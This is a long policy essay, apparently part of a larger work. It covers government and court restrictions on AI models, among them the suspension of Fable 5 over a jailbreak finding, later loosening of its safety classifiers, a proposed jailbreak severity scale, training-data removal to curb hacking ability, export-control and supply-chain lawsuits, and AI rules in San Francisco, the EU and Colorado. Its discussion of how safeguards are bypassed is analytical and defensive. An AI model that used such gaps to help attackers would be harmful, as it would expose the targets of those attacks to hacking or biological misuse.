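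The block rate of over 99% for the classifier that Anthropic added in June applies only to the technique in the Amazon report, not to jailbreaks or dangerous requests in general.

The new classifier probably kept very little from attackers. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's separate safeguards stop the request, the attacker still gets similar help. The classifier's main value may have been political, since it gave officials a specific fix they could test.

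Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a brief news summary, reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on an outside benchmark after its return than in June. This is weak evidence, since a lower score can have other causes, but it is consistent with what Anthropic described.

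Since then, Anthropic has mostly loosened the filters. In August it rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology homework with far fewer interruptions. Drug developers benefited much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

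The September update, Fable 5.1, cut cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% in Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let people use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The government shut the model down over that result, and less than three months later Anthropic permitted much the same activity.

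Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from knowing about a flaw than attackers do, a view that security experts have long held. The change suggests that the June margin was wider than necessary. Someone who supported the original margin could reply that other companies' models had also improved over the summer, so attackers had less to gain from Fable in particular.

Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Help Net Security puts the reduction at about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. For the same requests, 100 cybersecurity blocks under Fable 5 would have become roughly 40 under Fable 5.1 and 16 under Fable 5.2. This calculation is rough because Anthropic took the two percentages behind it from different sets of products.

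Anthropic says its latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. If so, the newest reduction in blocked requests is a real gain. Fewer blocks alone cannot establish this, because a company can also reduce blocks by letting more attacks through. Developers could make such claims easier to judge by publishing how many harmful requests their safeguards missed and how many harmless requests they blocked, using the same set of test requests before and after each change.

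### Grading jailbreaks

An agency that wants to avoid a recall every time someone finds a jailbreak needs a way to tell which ones matter. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
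- **Breadth:** How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The combined score places the jailbreak at a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

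Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero now because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

The Amazon finding would probably also score zero, if Anthropic is right that other public models could produce the same results. If the government had announced in advance that it would consider a suspension only at level 3 or above, officials who received Amazon's warning would have had to check what other models could do before acting. They could have asked for a repair while Fable 5 stayed online. The draft places no such limit on governments, so an agency would have to adopt one.

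The scale has two weaknesses for this purpose. A single judgement of zero capability gain can end the scoring, and the model's developer has a strong interest in that result, so a government laboratory or another neutral body would need to check the score. The scale also mostly measures what a jailbreak has already done, while officials in June feared what the same method might unlock next. Reviewers can raise a level, but that only partly addresses the fear.

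The scores will also fall as rival models improve, even if the attacks would do just as much damage. Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for judging whether withdrawing that one model would help. But if five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can report no capability gain because the other four are available. An agency would then need a rule that applied to all five.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

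A classifier evaluates a request without information about who sent it. A security tester hired by a bank and a criminal attacking the same bank may type identical words, though only the tester has permission. Anthropic therefore reserves Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for people and organisations that pass a check, and has done so through version 5.2.

Anthropic can also use the check to relax safeguards for one subject at a time. A scientist in its life-sciences programme gets Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. This approach restricts outsiders much less than the government's June list did, because a company that fails Anthropic's check can still use Fable for most of its work, while a company missing from the list could use neither model.

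Having two versions makes vetted users' accounts a target, since a criminal who stole one would not need a jailbreak. David Sacks's objection that Fable's guardrails might fail also still applies. To remove that risk, a developer would have to make sure the public model lacked the dangerous ability.

### Removing dangerous material from training

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports, so it could not rely on its own filter to catch misuse later. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, had found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, TechInformed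 reports.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model's hacking ability kept rising during the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

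To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot tested the released model and a version trained without it on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code that the model supplied. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for the other version.

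The removal therefore eliminated only about one success in ten, and an attacker might hardly notice the difference. This is probably because breaking software and repairing it require much the same knowledge. A model that can fix a memory error can usually also predict what would happen if nobody fixed it. Removing much more might have made the model worse at ordinary programming. The reduced ability also affects everyone who downloads the model, including defenders, and a hospital cannot apply to Moonshot for an exemption as it can for Mythos.

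Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But the companies that sell those closed models use filters to restrict the models' hacking abilities. An ordinary criminal may therefore get more help from a slightly weaker model that he can run and modify at home, so comparing raw ability understates the risk of releasing it.

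Anthropic held back a different skill when it trained version 5.2. According to Help Net Security, it limited the model's gains in some work that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. The model's performance on this work stayed at about the level of the cheaper Opus 5.5, and Anthropic says related abilities such as programming did not suffer. Some specialised skills may be easier than hacking to separate from general ability.

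Open models also affect which requests a closed model's filter should block. Under the categories that Anthropic published in July, finding a flaw is high-risk only if other widely available models cannot find it. Each time someone publishes a stronger open model, anyone can use it for some of the requests that Fable blocks, and blocking them then mainly inconveniences defenders who use Fable.

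## Challenges in court

A court can narrow or cancel a restriction over the agency's objection, whereas a list of approved users or a better filter can narrow it only if the agency agrees. American judges ask whether the agency had the power to impose the restriction, followed the required steps, gave reasons that fit the evidence and respected constitutional rights. They do not usually ask whether the restriction stops too many harmless uses, so an order can be much broader than its purpose requires and still be lawful. But a very broad order is easier to challenge because it is more likely to exceed the power the agency relied on.

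The lawsuit over the June 2026 order ended before any judge ruled on it. Anthropic had one victory and one defeat in its lawsuits over an earlier Pentagon blacklisting.

### Is using a model an export?

The June order required a licence for exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it restricted ordinary users only if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review doubts that it does. A user abroad who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but no copy of the model. For foreigners inside the United States, access counts as an export only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The agency has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

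A French student in Boston who uses Fable 5 for help with an essay learns nothing about how it works. But if Anthropic's foreign engineers handle the weights directly, that access is probably a release. Locking out Anthropic's own foreign researchers, which critics attacked, may therefore have been the most lawful part of the order.

The government would probably respond that people can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can recover the source code from it with much work. If sharing object code does not count as a release despite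 that possibility, neither should a chat with a model that could be distilled. This is a good argument, but a judge might think distillation is a more practical threat than recovering source code. Even then, the threat would justify limits on customers who send millions of questions much better than a limit on the student.

Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers could instead count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. Some answers might well contain such information, but Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

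In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless points out that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This explains why officials would want to act quickly, but it depends on use of the model being a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

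Even if using a model counts as an export, the rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible defense for Anthropic. But it is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them. The exemption would fit an open model, which anyone can download, much better than Fable 5.

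The department had no obviously better legal authority. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law can cover some cloud services, but it doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning. Challengers can therefore mainly argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

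### Free speech and licensing

The constitutional argument has a precedent in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and export law required him to get a licence first. He argued that this was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the question as unsettled. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects what people use a model to write but probably not the model's weights. On that view, the student in Boston has a better free-speech claim than Anthropic has for its model's weights.

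A free-speech claim would not rule out licensing. Mark and Scher want to require government approval before powerful models are released, and they expect courts to allow this if the process has adequate safeguards. The Supreme Court set out several safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, and later cases also required clear standards. The June order fell short of all these requirements.

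| Safeguard | What it prevents | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials refusing whomever they dislike | No published threshold for a dangerous model or jailbreak |
| A prompt decision | Officials blocking something by never deciding | In force "until further notice" |
| Prompt review by a court | Officials having the last word | No review unless somebody sued after the shutdown |
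| Burden of proof on the government | Applicants having to prove that they are harmless | A presumption that the department would refuse a licence |

Although these safeguards limit only how officials decide, they would probably make restrictions narrower too. An official who would soon have to prove to a judge that a bank in Toronto is dangerous has a good reason not to restrict the bank.

Mark and Scher also think an agency would need a new law from Congress to run a licensing system, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Their concern about speed is fair, but a judge can review an urgent order within days of its taking effect, so speed does not justify leaving out review altogether.

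### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Legion, the legal-software company that said it had lost a tool central to its work, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company is based in San Jose but that its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The order therefore applied directly to part of its staff, regardless of what Anthropic did about American users. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

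MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

No judge ruled on Legion's claims. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit probably did little to bring Fable 5 back, since Anthropic was already negotiating with the administration.

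Courts generally decide only live disputes, so an agency can often end a lawsuit by withdrawing the challenged measure. In a 2007 D.C. Circuit case, the State Department dropped its policy of refusing one company's applications to export arms. The appeals court then dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, and set aside the lower court's judgment. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, records that the government made a similar argument in 2021, after it stopped regulating files for 3D-printed guns under the arms-export rules.

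A court can continue a case after the government withdraws a restriction if it isn't clear that the government will refrain from doing the same thing again. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back, so Legion could have argued that its case should continue. But Legion had its tool back, and it would have been paying lawyers for a ruling that mainly helped other companies. No court has decided whether the June order was legal.

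### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic challenged an earlier restriction in court. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave it until 5 pm on 27 February 2026 to agree. According to the ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Trump and Hegseth used social media that afternoon to announce sweeping bans, and within a week the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

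| Measure | What it barred | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | California court found unlawful retaliation and granted an injunction |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | California court found that no law authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | California court struck it down |
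| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it | Appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Hegseth's post went furthest beyond military contracts. Under it, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These figures come from the company, but the government did not rebut them.

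### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued, and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. The ban on commercial dealings was the easiest issue to decide, because the government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorised it. They argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote, but Lin read his statement literally.

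The formal designation relied on Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that this means covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract negotiations. Hegseth also had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. This requirement is close to a test for overbreadth. He asserted that there were no such measures, but the record contained no sign that anyone had looked for them, and his six letters to congressional committees omitted the explanation. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

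Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond. The department mainly feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. At a hearing, Anthropic could have explained that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, which would have corrected a basic factual mistake before it led to a nationwide ban. The government eventually abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere in this way.

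Lin based the right to a hearing partly on a recent ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, for the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. Before labeling a company a security risk, the government must notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless there is real urgency. But the appeals court left Hesai's label in place while the government corrected the procedure, so a company can win on procedure and still be restricted.

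Finally, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" in his post, and the official who wrote the department's risk memo used it to complain about the company's conduct in the press. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, which makes it difficult to believe that he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

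The ruling narrowed the restriction without forcing anyone to use Claude. The department remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

### The appeals court's ruling

Challenges under the Supply Chain Security Act go straight to the appeals court. On 25 September, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Act defines risk more broadly than section 3252 does, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks.

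ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. But it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which Lin had accepted on much the same facts. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority excused the procedural failings because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is a weak reason to skip a hearing, because it would reduce officials' duty to hold one the less willing they were to listen.

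Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems more natural, because the words "otherwise manipulate" follow references to sabotage and malicious changes, and because every AI developer shapes what its model will do. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the Act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. A developer could be in trouble with one department for restricting its model and with another for not restricting it enough, as Anthropic was in 2026.

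On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because rulings in favour of the executive did not survive in three major cases there since 2018. This evidence is suggestive, but three cases are a small sample.

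For now the designation remains in force, and contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, remarks that the government "only had to win once". That is true for military work, but the lawsuits removed the two broadest measures, so other agencies may use Claude and the boot maker can use it for email again.

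### Proportionality in Europe

European judges can examine a restriction's breadth more directly. Under the EU's proportionality test, a restriction must be suitable for its aim, no stricter than necessary to achieve it, and not so burdensome that the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. A worldwide limit adopted without considering a narrower one would be unlikely to pass. Courts have also applied similar reasoning to governments' own use of AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate treaty, ruled against Russia after the Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester. Italy's ban on ChatGPT would have been a closer test of limits on deployment, but it ended without a ruling on its proportionality.

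### Delay, deference and goodwill

Lin's first ruling was fast for a court. If Legion's case had moved as quickly, its first ruling would have come around 10 July, more than a week after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's other case took six and a half months even though the appeals court expedited it. A lawsuit is therefore more useful against a restriction meant to last, such as the Pentagon's, than against a sudden suspension that the agency may soon lift.

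Judges are also reluctant to overrule officials on national security. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Lin agreed that the government deserved deference, but found no reasonable basis for its fear of sabotage. The Commerce Department would have had a stronger claim to deference in June, because it was responding to a new warning from Amazon.

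Anthropic was suing the Pentagon in two courts in June, but it did not sue over the Commerce Department's order. It said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The difference makes sense, because the Commerce Department could restore the models within days if talks went well, while Hegseth had called his decision final. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that the September ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

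Large developers may prefer informal control. Just Security's essay on Trump's June executive order, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that companies with access to the White House can gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive federal rules. Voluntary arrangements also leave courts little to review. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, a customer left off the list had no formal order to challenge. Customers can sue when there is an order, as Legion did, but they may know little about why the government acted, and they lose their main reason for suing once access returns.

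## Amending, delaying and repealing the rules

A company can sometimes get a single order lifted by negotiating, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A general rule in a statute or regulation stays in force until lawmakers or regulators change it. They can add an exemption, delay its requirements, replace it with a less strict rule or repeal it. Businesses and public agencies usually ask for changes because they think the rule is too broad. Civil-society groups sometimes reply that the rule was never too broad, and that lawmakers who say they are narrowing it are removing the part that protected people.

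### San Francisco outlaws its own phones

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. In *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors warned that the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live "free of continuous government monitoring". The ordinance made it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition, or any information that came from it.

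San Francisco's ordinance defined facial recognition technology as any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face. That definition covers both a police camera that picks a suspect out of a crowd and an iPhone that unlocks when its owner looks at it. The ban extended to obtaining and retaining the technology, so a department could break the law just by owning the phone. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) quotes a Wired report in which an aide to the ban's sponsor, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, said that city-issued iPhones were illegal even with Face ID turned off.

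The drafters had apparently thought about phones, since they exempted "personal communication devices" from the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology, which departments could use only under a policy that the supervisors had approved. But the ban used a separate term, "face recognition technology", and applied "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the exemption did not limit it.

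City employees discovered the problem when they took stock of what their departments already owned. The phones were unusually good evidence that the rule was too broad, since anyone could inspect them. The ban was also working as intended. Around the same time, police staff hurried to disable a system for searching mug shots by face, which Peskin's office had known nothing about.

Peskin sponsored the correction himself, and the supervisors passed it 11–0 in December 2019. Under San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), a department may keep a device that has facial recognition if it meets these conditions:

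- The manufacturer built the feature in, and the department cannot delete it.
- The department did not acquire the device for that feature.
- The department needs the device's other functions for essential city work.
- The department does not use the feature.

Before buying a new device, the department must also record in writing that it is not buying the device for facial recognition and that no version without the feature is available. Employees still have to unlock their phones with a passcode. Bloomberg Law's *San Francisco Fine Tunes Facial Recognition Policy* (2019) explains that the amendment also protects the city from a lawsuit if it responds within 30 days of notice of a violation.

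Techdirt accepted that the change might have been necessary but worried that the city had shown it could be persuaded to add exceptions to a new law. It feared that an exception for "critically necessary" devices would be read more broadly after a violent crime. The adopted text does not contain that phrase, and the ban on using the feature would apply no matter how necessary the device was. Oakland and Somerville avoided the problem by exempting municipal workers' phones in their own bans, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco tweaks facial recognition ban*.

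### Exemptions for the police

One way to tell whether an amendment narrows a rule or makes it ineffective is to check whether the amended rule still covers the harm that the original named. The phone exemption passes this test easily. Owning an iPhone with Face ID turned off does not involve monitoring the public, and an employee who used a city phone to identify strangers would still break the law.

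Proposition E, which San Francisco voters approved in March 2024, is much worse. It exempted police drones used in vehicle pursuits from the ordinance, including drones with facial recognition, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office audit *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). It also exempted the police department's public safety cameras. And it let the police try out any new surveillance technology for a year before proposing a policy for it, and keep using it afterwards unless the supervisors reject the policy. The exemptions for phones and for police are now in the same section of the San Francisco Administrative Code, but a drone that follows a car and identifies the people in it is government monitoring by facial recognition, which is the harm the supervisors named in 2019.

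Supporters wanted to reduce paperwork so that the police could use such tools more effectively. The auditors agreed that the ordinance was burdensome. For example, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park needed to go through the same approval process as a drone capable of facial recognition. But the auditors concluded that full or partial exemptions for criminal-justice departments undermined the law's protection of civil liberties and increased the risk of abuse.

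The auditors preferred to match oversight to risk. In nearby San Jose, a privacy office can approve low-risk uses after little review, and only high-risk uses need a city council vote. Under that system, the people counter would have needed little review, while the drone would have stayed under review. San Francisco has often done the reverse, because its exemptions depend on which department owns a device. For example, the sheriff's GPS trackers are exempt from the ordinance, but the probation department's are not.

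*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, published by the local news site 48 Hills in July 2026, says that Proposition E and what followed had "undercut into ineffectuality" the 2019 ban. It also notes that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen helped fund both the measure and the police department's new surveillance centre. "Ineffectuality" overstates the change, since the ban still covers most departments and most police uses of facial recognition. But the exempt uses include some that the ban's supporters had most reason to fear.

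The 2019 amendment may have opened a second gap. Originally, a department could not use "any information obtained from Face Recognition Technology". The amended clause adds the words "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". If a San Francisco officer sends a photograph to the police in neighbouring Daly City, who search for the face on their own computer, the original words clearly cover the result, but the amended words arguably don't. However, the ordinance excuses a department for accidentally receiving such information only if it did not ask for it, which suggests that asking is still illegal.

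The difference matters because Secure Justice, a non-profit, has sued the city over this practice. According to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), the group alleges that the police outsourced facial recognition to Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. The case was still going in July 2026. Whatever the court decides, the supervisors did not need the added words to legalise the phones, because the exemption for built-in features already did that.

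### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, to protect people's safety and rights. In November 2025, nine months before most of these duties were due to start, the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

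The European Commission's main complaint, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was that member states were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise the rules and that the technical standards companies needed did not yet exist. A firm can't easily show that its hiring software is accurate enough, for example, if there is no agreed way to measure accuracy. Many people already considered the August 2026 date unrealistic, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman.

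The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, and its preference prevailed. Parliament had voted for its version by 569 to 45, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports.

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

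| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The same marks, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
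| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The earlier bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models also stayed in force. The Omnibus partly expands the Act, because it adds a ban on sexual images.

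Lawmakers also narrowed some definitions and duties. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a regulated product. Lawmakers worried that the old definition of this term covered too much, so the new one clarifies that a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function. A feature that tidies the menus on a hospital's drug pump should therefore fall outside the definition, unless its failure could endanger a patient. San Francisco's phone exemption is the same kind of narrowing.

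The final law keeps a registration duty that the Commission had proposed to delete, but shortens the form. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area can conclude that the system is not high-risk, perhaps because it only does preparatory work, but the Act then requires the provider to register it in a public database. Without this duty, outsiders would have found it harder to identify providers who had exempted themselves too readily.

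The evidence for the delay was strong on readiness but weak on costs and benefits. The Commission received 513 responses to its main call for evidence and also consulted small businesses. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, which is at most about one euro for each EU resident. But it did not prepare a formal impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing, although a shorter delay was an obvious one.

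The Commission also expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, because its proposal did not change the substance of the requirements. That overlooks people whom high-risk systems treat badly before the requirements apply. Requirements that start in December 2027 do not help someone whom faulty hiring software rejects early that year.

Some of the loss will continue after the delay ends, because a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The extra sixteen months therefore give companies more time to bring exempt products to market. Many of these exemptions may not last long, since software companies change their products often, but a company that wants to keep one has a reason to avoid significant design changes.

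### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024. The law regulated high-risk systems and gave companies an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning an automated system's unfair treatment of a protected group. Organisations that used certain high-risk systems would have needed risk-management measures, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

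None of this took effect. Lawmakers moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and on 1 May 2026 sponsors introduced a replacement bill, SB 26-189. Both chambers had passed it by 9 May, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Technology companies had pressed hardest for the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry feared the 2024 act would impose heavy costs and deter companies from doing business in the state. The AI developer x.AI also brought a legal challenge, which could still delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

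The bill passed eight days after it was introduced, but Taft describes it as the result of several years of negotiation that included groups wanting stronger consumer protection. The fear that companies would leave was a prediction. Because the act never took effect, nobody could measure what it cost or how much discrimination it prevented.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire or promote them. Companies must give notice, keep records and provide for human review. Law firms describe the new law as much narrower than the old one. Lawmakers mainly reduced what companies have to do, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the law still applies broadly to the use of AI in such decisions.

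The biggest loss is the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature removed, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Notice and human review are a poor substitute, because discrimination often shows only in a pattern across many decisions. Suppose a warehouse in Denver uses software to screen 500 men and 500 women who are equally qualified, and it passes 200 of the men but only 150 of the women. Each of the 350 rejected women can learn that software was involved and perhaps ask a person to review the decision, but the reviewer may find a plausible reason for each rejection, such as a gap in employment. Someone has to compare the two groups to see the problem, and the old duty gave the company a reason to do that before anyone complained.

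The new law still addresses discrimination indirectly. The records it requires may help a rejected applicant prove a case under ordinary discrimination law, and a company that knows people can ask for a review may choose its software more carefully. The change can therefore fairly be described as both a reduction in paperwork and a partial loss of protection against discrimination.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

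The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule regulated exports of advanced AI chips and would have created the first US export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule was meant to keep adversaries from getting what they needed to build advanced AI.

The rule sorted the world into three groups. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how it treated each one:

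| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States' 18 closest allies and partners, such as Canada and Britain | Almost no restriction | Companies based in this group could store them in secure data centres |
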